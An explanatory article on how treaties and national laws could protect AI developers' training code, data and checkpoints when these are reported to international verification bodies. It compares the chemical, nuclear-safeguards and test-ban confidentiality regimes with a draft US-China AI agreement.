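# Legal guarantees protecting AI developer data held by international bodies

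## What developers would hand over and how it could get out

An AI developer trains a model in a training run, a very large computation that takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would require developers to report their largest runs to a body that states set up together, so that governments could check whether anyone was breaking agreed limits. The reports would contain training-run data, which would cover the amount of computation, the hardware, the code and the training data used, and perhaps include saved copies of the model. Companies guard most of this closely. Legal guarantees for such data are promises in treaties and national laws about who may see it, who may demand it, and what happens if it leaks.

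As of early December 2026, no international organisation appears to hold data of this kind about frontier models, the most capable of their day. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has studied how AI changes chemical research and wants AI companies to engage with it, but it cannot compel them to submit their model evaluations, as Tech Policy Press noted in *The world has arms control regimes but AI companies are not answering*. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) described two newer bodies: a United Nations scientific panel of 40 experts that began work in February 2026, and a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that China launched in July with 29 signatory countries. Nothing public suggests either receives reports on training runs.

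Developers already share information with governments. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* mentions voluntary agreements with the US and British government institutes that test AI models, and its signature of the European Union's code of practice. The code is the closest existing case to developers giving data to an international body. According to the *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a "Model Report" by the time they put a model on the market, and update it at least every six months for their most capable models. But the report only has to describe the architecture, training method and data at a high level. The EU also has its own courts and directly binding laws, so for a firm, dealing with the EU is more like dealing with a national regulator than with a treaty body.

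Support for wider international oversight grew during 2026. In June, OpenAI called for an international organisation to coordinate a slowdown of frontier development (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Researchers had already drafted more detailed schemes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposed a treaty with audits of models, information security and governance for development above a computation threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding for developers, and was written at the Machine Intelligence Research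 Institute, a research nonprofit. Developers would have to hand over all training code, all training data and an estimate of total computation before a run began, and provide saved copies of the model on request.

### What a report might contain

A body that only wanted to know the size of a training run could ask for one number, but checking that number involves sensitive material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way to check. A data centre keeps a register of the work its chips have done, and a verifier re-runs part of the declared work on other machines to see whether the results match. To repeat a stretch of training, the verifier needs the code, the relevant data and a saved copy of the model to start from. Scher and Thiergart therefore wanted the re-running to happen in a data centre that every party trusts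 not to leak.

Total computation is the least revealing item. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total at about six times the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers the model uses to process each piece of text, or token) times the number of tokens. A run of 10^26 operations could therefore involve a model with a trillion active parameters and about 17 trillion tokens, or a model half that size and twice as many tokens. A rival who sees only the total cannot tell which, but one who learns the parameter count from another source can calculate the amount of text.

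Hardware records can reveal how efficiently a developer keeps its chips busy, which is a closely held engineering result. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in a standard number format. At half that speed, 25,000 of them need about 94 days to complete 10^26 operations. Anyone who knows the total number of operations, the number of chips and the dates can reverse this calculation to work out the developer's efficiency. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes the wider point that even a series of aggregate reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that information on networks and chip use can expose its bottlenecks.

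Training code specifies the model's architecture, the order and settings of each training stage, and the fixes that keep a large run from failing. Training data matters partly for its content and partly for the developer's choices, such as what to filter out and in what proportions to mix the rest. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the model's parameters at one point in training. For most purposes, anyone who has a late checkpoint and the software to run it has the model without having paid to train it.

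A rival that lacks chips would gain most from a finished checkpoint, because it could not have produced one itself. A rival with plenty of chips would probably gain more from the code, since a stolen model is outdated within months, while a better training method can be used for every later model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also treats the security of model parameters and the security of "algorithmic secrets" as separate problems. Both kinds of secret fit on a portable drive. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and the code takes up far less.

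### Why disclosure cannot be undone

Trade secret law protects most of this information. Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's 1994 treaty on intellectual property, sets three conditions that national laws broadly follow. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the relevant field, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The first condition applies to the information "as a body" and in its precise arrangement. This matters for training code because many of the individual techniques appear in published papers, and the secret is which ones the developer chose and how it set them.

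Some information in a report would not meet this test. For example, the start date of a run may have little value a month later. Such information can still count as confidential business information, a wider category that covers private commercial or financial information a firm gives to an authority. Some laws protect the whole category.

A patent gives its holder an exclusive right to a published invention for a term of years, but a trade secret gives no such right. Competitors may lawfully discover the same information independently, and once it becomes generally known, protection ends for every firm that held the secret, even one that did nothing wrong. A court can order a thief to stop using a stolen method and pay for the damage, but it cannot make a rival's engineers forget what they read, and it has little power over strangers who downloaded a file in good faith. The developer also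 cannot replace a leaked training method as it would a stolen password.

Losing secrets does less harm as they age, since details of a two-year-old model may be worth little in a field that moves this fast. But this would help firms little under the agreements being discussed. Those agreements ask for declarations in advance, so the body would hold the secrets when they were newest.

Under the third condition, a firm that gives a secret to someone with no duty to keep it confidential may have stopped taking reasonable steps to protect it, and so may lose its claim even if nothing leaks. A binding duty of confidentiality on the recipient therefore helps preserve the firm's claim from the day of submission.

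### The path of one submission

Suppose a developer in the United States plans a run of 10^26 operations, and the United States has joined an agreement under which states must declare runs of that size in advance and accept monitoring. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report to the federal government at the same threshold, until President Trump revoked it in 2025. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid the run outright because it sets its ceiling at 10^24, so this example assumes a looser agreement, like the one Daley used as a reference case. The body that receives declarations has its seat in another country, the host state, and keeps its files with a commercial cloud company whose servers are in a third country.

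| Part of the submission | Contents | Who ends up with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Total computation, number and type of chips, site, start and end dates | US government, secretariat, storage provider, all member states |
| Technical file | Architecture, training method, full training code, description of the training data | US government, secretariat, storage provider; member states only if the rules allow it |
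| Saved copy of the model | One checkpoint from late in the run, on request | Secretariat and storage provider |

Treaties bind states, so a US developer would normally report to its own government, as a US statute would require. A federal department would check the declaration and the technical file, keep a copy of each, and send them to the international body. The department's copies would be subject to American law on public records, court orders and congressional oversight, whatever the treaty provides for the international body's copies.

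The secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, receives the file next. Its analysts come from many countries, and some may be on loan from governments they will return to. They compare the declaration with other evidence and report to the member states. Those states will want enough detail to judge for themselves, and how much they should get will be among the hardest points to negotiate. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would pass information about declared runs to the United States and China so that each could verify independently. An American developer's information would therefore go, by design, to the government of its main foreign competitors.

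The storage provider has no part in the agreement and no interest in the contents of the files, but it physically holds them and must obey the courts of the countries where it operates.

Some data might not need to leave the developer. Inspectors might read the code at the developer's own site, or secure computation might let a verifier confirm a claim without seeing the underlying data. Where these methods work, they leave less for the law to protect, though the developer would still send its declaration to the international body.

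### Four ways the data can escape

The member states might receive the technical file through permitted onward sharing, where the agreement lets the secretariat send it to them. Because this breaks no rule, the developer has nobody to sue, and its only protection is in how the rules are written. They could limit what the secretariat may pass on, or they could require originator consent, under which data moves only if the party that supplied it agrees. If that party is the US government rather than the developer, Washington could consent over the developer's objection.

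Compelled disclosure happens when someone outside the agreement uses a legal power to demand the data. A publisher suing the developer over copyright might seek a court order requiring the cloud company to hand over the description of the training data. A journalist might file a request with the US department under freedom-of-information law, which lets the public demand documents from public authorities. Trade secrecy law gives some protection against such demands. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, criticised American courts for protecting trade secrets too much, by denying criminal defendants the source code behind the evidence against them. But a judge can also refuse this protection, or order that the opposing side's experts receive the code under a promise of secrecy. Rules that don't leave the decision to a judge give stronger protection, such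 as an organisation's immunity from legal process or a statutory exemption from disclosure.

In a leak or theft, somebody breaks the rules, such as an analyst who copies the checkpoint before leaving for a new job or a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the storage provider. The law can require good security beforehand. Afterwards it can punish the culprit and compensate the victim, but only if someone identifies the culprit and a court has jurisdiction over them. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not learn of the loss until a suspiciously similar model appears.

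Finally, a member state can misuse a declaration without publishing it. The state receives the declaration lawfully, keeps it secret, and then uses it to plan export controls, open a competition case or advise its own AI companies. Such misuse is hard to prove because the information never becomes public. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues examined the related case of states that transfer AI knowledge to one another. They expected the risk of misuse by the recipient to remain the main limit on such agreements, even with better technical tools. Daley added that the monitored party must also consider what an adversary could infer from stored data with later, stronger systems. He considers it too weak for inspectors to promise to ignore what they do not need, and thinks the inspected party should be able to verify what the body collected, kept and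 disclosed. These risks call for a legal rule that limits use to the stated purpose, a date by which the secretariat must delete the files, and a right to audit compliance with both.

A guarantee that covers all four has to contain a duty, a protection from outside demands, and a remedy. The duty tells the secretariat, its staff and the member states what they may do with the data. It does not bind a court in the third country, which never signed the agreement and may order the cloud company to produce the file. The protection covers such an order, but it does not restrain a member state that already has a copy. The remedy lets the developer bring a complaint and recover compensation, which gives those bound by the duty a reason to comply. The protection and the remedy also conflict, because the immunity that keeps the publisher's lawyers out of the organisation's files will, unless the agreement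 provides otherwise, also keep out the developer's lawyers when the developer wants to sue the organisation over a leak.

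## Confidentiality clauses in arms control treaties

Arms control treaties set out duties of confidentiality in more detail than protections or remedies, because international inspectors have visited private chemical and nuclear plants for decades. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects commercial chemical factories as well as weapons sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civil nuclear facilities do not divert material to weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect explosions. All three have a written duty to protect what they learn, but their treaties differ sharply on how much other member states may see.

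### The duties in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the fullest confidentiality clauses. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017), the rulebook that puts them into practice, begins by quoting the two main ones. Under Article VIII(5), the OPCW must verify compliance in the least intrusive way that is still timely and effective. It may request only the data it needs, and it must take "every precaution" to protect confidential information about civil and military facilities. This wording became a standard formula, repeated almost unchanged in the test-ban treaty of 1996 and in a draft verification protocol for biological weapons that states never adopted.

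The rule limiting collection to necessary data would protect an AI developer less than it protects a chemical firm. An inspector can often find out whether a plant makes a banned substance without learning the recipe for the permitted product. But re-running part of a training run requires the code, the data and a checkpoint, so all of these would count as necessary. The rule on intrusiveness is similarly weak because it allows a more intrusive method when a milder one would be too slow or would fail to serve its purpose.

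Article VII(6) of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a member state that receives information in confidence from the OPCW to keep it confidential, give it special handling, and use it only in connection with its rights and obligations under the Convention. The last requirement formally bars a government from using a declaration to advise its own companies, but compliance is harder to check. A government must answer if the OPCW asks how it handles the information, but the handling rules give the OPCW no power to search the government's files.

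The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids staff to disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, even after they leave. Each employee also signs a secrecy agreement that lasts through their employment and for five years afterwards, which is longer than most training secrets would keep their value. Inspectors may not record information they come across by accident if it is unrelated to compliance. The secretariat must give a member state at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to confidential information about that state.

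The Annex is harder to change than the Policy. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the Annex has the same binding force as the Convention's articles. The Policy is a decision of the Conference of the States Parties, the assembly of all members, which amended it in 2005 and 2017 without changing the treaty. A firm that wanted a lasting promise would therefore want it in the annex of an AI agreement rather than in a later rulebook.

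### How a document becomes confidential

Part II of the OPCW Policy turns the treaty articles into working principles, such as the rule that the OPCW must specify as precisely as possible what information it requires. Part III defines information broadly enough to include chemical samples, and an inspector's clothes can be a source of it.

A document becomes confidential when the member state that supplied it, and to which it refers, designates it as confidential. The Annex does not require the state to give reasons. The Director-General, who heads the secretariat, can also treat information as confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage the state concerned or the working of the Convention. In making that judgement, the Director-General has to balance four factors:

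- the damage that disclosure could do to a member state, to a firm or other body there, to one of its nationals, or to the Convention or the OPCW;
- the selective advantage that disclosure could give to a person, a state or a firm;
- the basic requirements of effective verification;
- the benefits of spreading general information about how the Convention works, so that people accept and trust it.

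The selective advantage factor suits training-run data well because a leaked training method might save a competitor months of experiments without doing its owner measurable damage. The factors also cover firms, which the Annex's own test omits.

Under Part IV of the Policy, the secretariat must examine everything it receives for confidential content and define how much access each post needs. Member states should protect OPCW information at least as well as they protect comparable secrets of their own. The standard therefore varies among the OPCW's 193 members, and a declaration sent to all of them would be only as safe as it was in the member state with the weakest protection.

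Part V sets three classes. Information is "Restricted" if unauthorised disclosure would be prejudicial to a state, a firm or the Convention, "Protected" if it may cause substantial damage, and "Highly Protected" if it would cause serious damage. For example, the Policy lists unpublished technical details of production processes as Protected, and process diagrams, exact process settings and customer lists as Highly Protected. By analogy, training code would belong in the highest class.

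The state that supplies a document chooses its classification, and nobody may lower or remove it without that state's written consent. If the state leaves a sensitive document unmarked, the Director-General gives it a provisional classification and consults the state. A classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date. The Policy has rules for destroying files securely, but it sets no general deadline for the secretariat to delete declarations. A government may not use confidentiality to hide a violation, or to hold back documents that the Convention requires the secretariat to send to other members.

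Part VI covers daily handling. Rank alone does not entitle anyone in the secretariat to see confidential information, and the secretariat must record who has had access to each item and when. Employees normally need the registered consent of an authorised senior colleague to copy a Highly Protected document. The Policy also notes that combining several documents may produce something more sensitive than any of its sources. A series of reports on training runs carries this risk.

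One of the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality safeguards would probably fail for AI. The convention's secretariat has to store information in a form that does not directly identify the facility, as far as effective verification allows. This can work in an industry with thousands of plants. But few companies train models with 10^26 operations, so anyone who saw a training run's start date and number of chips could probably guess which company ran it.

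### Sharing with governments and release to outsiders

The OPCW's confidentiality policy uses "release" only for disclosure beyond the organisation and its member states' governments. Passing information to those governments is called "dissemination" and has separate rules. A developer who read only the rules on release, which rely heavily on consent, would overestimate how well the policy protects information.

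Much onward sharing happens without consent. The OPCW Annex requires the secretariat to routinely give members the data they need to be sure that others are complying, including initial and annual declarations. The Policy calls members' need to know this information "unconditional", whatever its class. If a government marks its declaration Highly Protected, the other 192 members are still entitled to it, and the marking only affects how they must handle it.

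Other confidential information may go to a member state for a particular purpose, such as clearing up a suspicion or settling a dispute. The Director-General, or one senior official with delegated authority, must first confirm that the receiving state needs it. As a general rule, they must also get the agreement of the state that supplied the information or to which it refers, which is a form of originator consent with the government as originator.

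Inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If necessary, the secretariat must put the reports into a less sensitive form before sending them to anyone except the inspected state. But the inspected state cannot strike a fact from the preliminary findings if the inspectors still consider it relevant after full consultation.

Part VII governs the release of information. The Director-General may publish general information that does not relate specifically to any member, facts about the organisation itself, and unclassified information about a state that has agreed to publication. Confidential information may be released outside governments if it refers to one particular state and that state consents. In all other cases, the Conference or the Executive Council, a smaller body of elected members, must decide. They might approve release to bring a violation before the United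 Nations Security Council.

Whether these bodies could override a state's refusal is unclear. One paragraph of Part VII lets them decide whenever the state has not consented. Another requires the Director-General to obtain the state's written consent while preparing the proposal, and bars the state from withholding it to avoid its obligations. A government that wanted to block a release would cite the written consent requirement. A majority on the Council could answer that the Annex, which ranks above the Policy, lists state consent and approved release procedures as separate grounds for release. A developer therefore cannot be sure that its government has a veto.

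### A firm depends on its government

These rights all belong to member states. The Policy mentions firms as parties that disclosure might harm, but a firm cannot designate a document as confidential, choose its class or refuse consent to its release. Nor does the firm deliver the document, because information from a member state must come through an official representative. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), which explains how to judge sensitivity, is likewise for the staff of National Authorities, the government offices that deal with the OPCW.

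A government and a firm can have different interests. The US government might accept wide circulation of American declarations because it wanted the same detail about Chinese ones. A developer that trains abroad would face a further difficulty if an AI agreement followed the pattern of chemical declarations, which concern facilities on a state's territory or under its control. The government of the country with the data centre would then classify the training run, even if the developer had its headquarters elsewhere.

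National law can let a company object to sending its information to an international body. Under the rules of the NRC, the United States nuclear regulator, a company can ask the regulator not to physically send sensitive information to the IAEA. The regulator considers the owner's competitive position, the American undertaking to cooperate with the IAEA, and the IAEA's own duty to protect secrets. A request to withhold information from the public does not count as such a request unless the company specifically refers to the rule. The regulator may still send the IAEA information that it has agreed to keep from the public. An AI developer would need a similar procedure, preferably with a right to challenge the decision in court before the information left the country.

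### The IAEA shares less with its members

The main confidentiality clause for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is paragraph 5 of *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), its model for agreements with states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. By default, it may not publish what it learns through its inspections or pass it to any state, organisation or person. It may give specific information to its Board of Governors, and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as the IAEA's responsibilities require. It may publish even a summary of the nuclear material under inspection only if the Board decides to do so and the states directly concerned agree.

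Commercial rivalry helps explain this caution. In 1967 Japan and the European Community members without nuclear weapons objected to a draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they feared that inspectors would learn their industrial secrets while countries with nuclear weapons escaped inspection. The IAEA's rules at the time, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), let the Board publish summary lists of inspected items without the consent of the states concerned. The 1972 model required their consent.

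The exception that lets the IAEA share confidential information with its Board could matter more to AI developers than the general rule against disclosure. The IAEA Statute gives ten Board seats to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and further seats to the leading member in any region that those ten leave out. A similar board for AI would almost certainly include both the United States and China. Paragraph 5 of the model agreement binds the IAEA but not the governments on its Board, because each agreement is a contract between the IAEA and the inspected state, and sitting on the Board does not make another government a party to it. The model agreement also has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that recipient states may use information only for the treaty's purposes.

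The inspected state has some control over what information leaves the country and who sees it. Under paragraph 8, it can ask the IAEA to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises. The information then stays there, as long as inspectors can easily return to it. The state must also consent to each inspector, though repeated refusals can be referred to the Board. If the state believes that the IAEA has told the Board too much, it can usually take the dispute to arbitration, but the company that owns the secret has no such right under the agreement.

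In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol that requires states to declare more, including certain nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. They must also make every reasonable effort to report some privately funded research. To address the added risk of disclosure, Article 15 requires a "stringent regime" that includes principles for handling information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches. In a statement from the period, published by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA acknowledged that some of the new measures were sensitive and said it was updating its secrecy rules. But Article 15 leaves the contents of the regime to the IAEA's Board, which approves it and reviews it periodically. The Board can therefore revise many rules of the kind that the chemical treaty fixes in its Annex.

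The Additional Protocol provides for managed access, under which inspectors and the state agree on limits to protect commercially sensitive information during a visit. These limits must not prevent the IAEA from obtaining credible assurance that a site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. At a data centre, inspectors might agree not to view screens showing the training code, but they probably could not accept this limit if they had no other way to establish what the chips were computing.

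Article VII(F) of the Statute also places a personal duty on the Director General and staff not to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information, "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency". This qualification leaves room for dispute, because reporting to the Board is one of those responsibilities. Iran's state news agency, IRNA (2021), quoted a spokesman, Kamalvandi, who cited the article when complaining that the IAEA's reports were too detailed. A state under suspicion has an obvious motive to say this, but the complaint shows that an inspected state and an international body can read the same clause very differently. Similar disputes would be likely over AI reports.

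The IAEA's record is also an imperfect guide because its strictest inspection duties fall on states without nuclear weapons, while the United States and China accept inspection only at facilities they offer. In an AI agreement, these two countries would supply most of the sensitive data.

### The test-ban treaty's open monitoring data

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022) combines a confidentiality duty with wide access to data. Article II(6) gives the organisation confidentiality duties similar to those in the chemical weapons treaty, and Article II(7) requires member states to protect what they receive in confidence. But the treaty also entitles every member to the monitoring network's raw and processed data, so that each can judge for itself whether a tremor was an earthquake or a nuclear explosion. The treaty has not entered into force because some of the states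 that must ratify it have not done so. A preparatory commission runs the network in the meantime.

The data come from instruments. For example, the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* provides for 80 stations that measure radioactive substances in the air and send their results to an International Data Centre. These measurements seldom reveal much about a company's products, so states can share them widely without exposing trade secrets.

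If an AI agreement relied on power meters at a data centre, or on devices that count the work done by each chip, the readings would show when a developer trained models and how steadily its chips ran. Open access to those readings would give rival governments a detailed record of the developer's schedule and efficiency, even if the code never left the data centre.

### What other governments would see

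The following table shows how the three sets of rules would apply to an American developer that declares a run of 10^26 operations if an AI agreement copied each set with as few changes as possible.

| Part of the submission | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA model agreement | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | All member states may have it | Board members only, as far as the Board needs it | All member states, where the figures come from the monitoring network |
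| Technical file | Normally only with US government consent, if the file is separate from the declaration | File can stay on US premises; Board may receive specific details it needs | General duty of confidentiality applies |
| Saved copy of the model | Can stay at the developer's site if needed only for an inspection there | Same as the technical file, if the on-premises rule extends to models | General duty of confidentiality applies |

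Under the chemical rules, every interested government could work out the developer's efficiency from the declaration alone, as in the earlier example of 25,000 H100 chips running for 94 days. Negotiators could make the result less precise by asking for ranges, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for the output of some widely produced chemicals. If the developer declared only that it used between 20,000 and 50,000 chips, its calculated efficiency could be anywhere from 25 to 62 per cent of maximum speed. The declaration would still show that the run exceeded the reporting threshold, but it would be harder to check against chip purchase records.

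The protection of the technical file depends on how the agreement defines a declaration. Chemical declarations omit much of the detail about how a plant works. Inspectors normally see process diagrams and settings only during a visit, and the plant may keep these papers locked up. If an AI agreement instead made the training code part of the declaration, the chemical rules would entitle every member to a copy, and no marking by the US government could stop the secretariat from sending it.

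An inspection prompted by suspicion could also expose some of the data to a rival government. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a challenge inspection of another member's site and propose an observer to accompany the inspectors. If China did this at an American data centre, the United States could refuse to admit the observer. If it admitted the observer, that person might see some confidential information, and China would have to ensure that its law provided penalties and remedies for any breach of confidentiality by its observer.

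A chemical sample is the nearest equivalent of an AI checkpoint in the confidentiality rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality treats samples as information, since analysis may reveal more than the inspectors were looking for, and says they may be classified as Highly Protected. Inspectors can send samples to designated laboratories outside the secretariat, which must sign secrecy agreements and later destroy or return the samples. Requiring return would protect a checkpoint less well, because the laboratory may still have a perfect copy, whereas after returning a chemical sample it has only the results of its analysis. A similar rule for AI would therefore need some way to verify deletion, or a ban on moving the checkpoint.

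## What drafts of AI agreements promise developers

The most detailed draft of an AI agreement, which Scher and colleagues released in November 2025, forbids inspectors from taking data out of a training facility but lets the international body ask for copies of the model. The version they published in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026 keeps the same framework, in which a coalition led by the United States and China limits AI training and research. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans, and AI companies' secrets get much less attention.

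An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would serve as the secretariat, under a Director-General whom the Council appoints and can recall. Any training run between 10^22 operations and the draft's ceiling of 10^24 would need a report and written approval. This range includes a run of 5 × 10^23 operations, which a thousand H100 chips at half speed would finish in about 12 days. Such a run is far smaller than a frontier run, but its code could contain the same methods the developer used for its largest models.

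### Supervised access to code and data

Under Article IV, the technical body's staff get supervised access to the code and data that a developer must report, with a log of who has seen what and safeguards against copying. They may review this material at the training facility or through an approved secure system. If a developer does not give them enough access, the body can refuse permission for the training run. Scher and colleagues say the access restrictions should protect contents such as trade secrets, health records and classified data.

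The ban on removing data protects large files better than it protects ideas. Nobody can memorise a training data set, but an experienced engineer who reads the code could probably remember the order of the developer's training stages. Article IV also requires inspectors representing the United States and China to be at the facility, check the code, and approve each run in writing. An inspector working for the Chinese government would therefore read an American developer's code before every run of this size.

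The inspectors check the code against a list of permitted techniques that the technical body maintains. A developer could use a secret method in a monitored run only after the body had approved it. The draft does not specify whether the list would be public or how much detail each entry would give. But developers everywhere would need to know which techniques are permitted, so approval could reveal at least that a method exists and works.

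### Everything goes to the United States and China

Article X requires the division that collects information to take "precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets". The wording comes from the IAEA's model agreement, which requires "every precaution". The same article later requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, without filtering or withholding anything. The duty to protect secrets therefore only limits disclosure to everyone else.

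Scher and colleagues give three reasons for this. They expect both governments to insist on judging compliance for themselves, using their own intelligence agencies, because neither would trust the other or rely on a shared body. Two independent checks also provide a backup if the technical body misses something. Finally, the central body has few functions, so the two powers give up less autonomy. These are good reasons if the alternative is no agreement. The United States and China would both have to trust a secretariat that could withhold evidence from either of them, and no such body exists for AI.

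The draft puts developers at serious risk because, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no general rule that a government receiving the information must keep it confidential or use it only to check compliance. If the Chinese government passed an American training method to a Chinese company, it would not break any express term of the draft. China could also block any later attempt to add such a rule, because amendments need the consensus of the Council.

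The ceiling on training would make some of these secrets more valuable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A Chinese developer that learned a method worth one year of progress could use 5 × 10^23 operations to reach a capability that would otherwise take 1.5 × 10^24, which is above the ceiling. This would be lawful, because any method in approved American code would already be on the permitted list.

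However, a ban on frontier training would destroy much of the commercial value of knowing how to train frontier models. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would cede the American lead in AI and might lead to leaks of sensitive information. They consider both less serious than the risk of human extinction from an AI race. A firm that doubts their estimate of that risk would have little reason to accept the terms.

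On-site review protects a developer's code better than submission does, because the technical body can pass on only what it has. If its staff read the code at the developer's facility and take no copy, the two governments receive only the staff's notes and findings, although the governments' own inspectors will also have seen the code. Article IV permits this arrangement but does not guarantee it, so a developer would want its government to insist on on-site review for every run.

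### Copies of the model and reports by employees

A different rule applies to checkpoints. The technical body may test them and the finished model at its own facilities, but under Article XIII, states do not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. This is the only provision in the draft that gives the owner of a secret a right of consent. However, Article X entitles the United States and China to everything the body receives, which could include checkpoints. A developer's lawyers would argue that the specific rule on models overrides the general one, but the draft does not settle the point.

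The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the details of the body's tests as secret by default in its *Summary* of the draft (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Article X, because test results are information that the body generates. Article XIII also lets the Director-General release detailed information to states or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Each Council member has a veto over the technical body's decisions, so the United States could block a release, but only if it heard of the plan in time.

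Employees could also disclose a firm's secrets. Article X protects people who, in good faith, give the coalition or any member state credible information about a violation or a serious danger. It makes non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against such reports and requires members to prevent retaliation, including lawsuits. An engineer at an American company could take evidence of a hidden training run directly to the Chinese government, and the company could not sue for breach of contract. This protection is needed because satellite images cannot show what a firm's code does. But the draft does not require the engineer to remove trade secrets that are unnecessary to prove the violation, or to go to the technical body first.

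### Subjects the draft does not cover

None of the draft's fifteen articles covers the inviolability of archives, immunity from legal process, liability for a leak, or freedom-of-information requests. The technical body would have no express protection if a court ordered it to produce a developer's file, and the developer would have no express right to compensation if the body lost the file.

Only states can use the article on disputes. Its penalties, such as sanctions or the loss of AI hardware, apply to states that break the agreement. The draft makes it a violation to reveal a whistleblower's identity without authorisation, but has no equivalent rule for trade secrets.

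Scher and colleagues present the text as an example and leave many details to annexes, so the gaps do not mean that they rejected these protections. But their notes on what the annexes should contain cover chip definitions and monitoring methods, not confidentiality. Negotiators who started from this text would have to add most of the legal protection.

The paper also outlines a less demanding early stage before the full agreement, in which the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not model weights (the parameters stored in a checkpoint) or algorithms. The two governments would also notify each other before major training runs. Developers would risk much less under this arrangement, although a rival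 could still draw conclusions from the hardware figures.

Scher and Thiergart proposed a trusted data centre, and Daley proposed audits. Both proposals put more emphasis on limiting what the verifier can keep. Such audits would not work if data were shared unfiltered, because no developer could inspect the files of the American and Chinese intelligence services.

### What government institutes receive and share

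Firms already share some unreleased work under much looser arrangements, such as OpenAI's voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model. The company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. These testers study how a model behaves, so they do not need the code or data that produced it.

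The American and British institutes belong to an international network of similar bodies, whose members agreed to share research and test results "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what is appropriate. By default, an institute would not share information with the network if it is proprietary, or if a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security, though it might still share it with a trusted ally. It would share information that raises neither concern and decide unclear cases individually.

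| Category | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | Share |
| Uncertain | Detailed test methods, capability forecasts, results of pre-release tests once the model is public | Decide case by case |
| High trust | Model weights, proprietary data sets, algorithmic secrets, test results before release | Do not share with the network |

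Almost everything in a technical file on a training run would fall into the high-trust category. The institutes would therefore not share this kind of information with a network made up largely of friendly countries, even though the draft by Scher and colleagues would let a Chinese inspector read it. The difference arises mainly because the network seeks common standards, which do not require a developer's code, while a treaty body has to find out whether a developer is cheating.

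The institutes also have a practical reason to limit what they share. Thurnherr warned that companies might withhold information if an institute shared it too widely and had no legal power to demand it. She added that good relations with companies could matter less if the institutes gained that power. A treaty would make reporting compulsory, so a secretariat could be careless with companies' data and still receive it. Binding duties would therefore have to provide the protection that now comes from the institutes' need for companies' goodwill.

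### The terms for outside evaluators

Private evaluators now get closer to a developer's training secrets. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote private reports, and each company then approved which non-public information METR could publish.

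Some agreements gave the company even more control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments.

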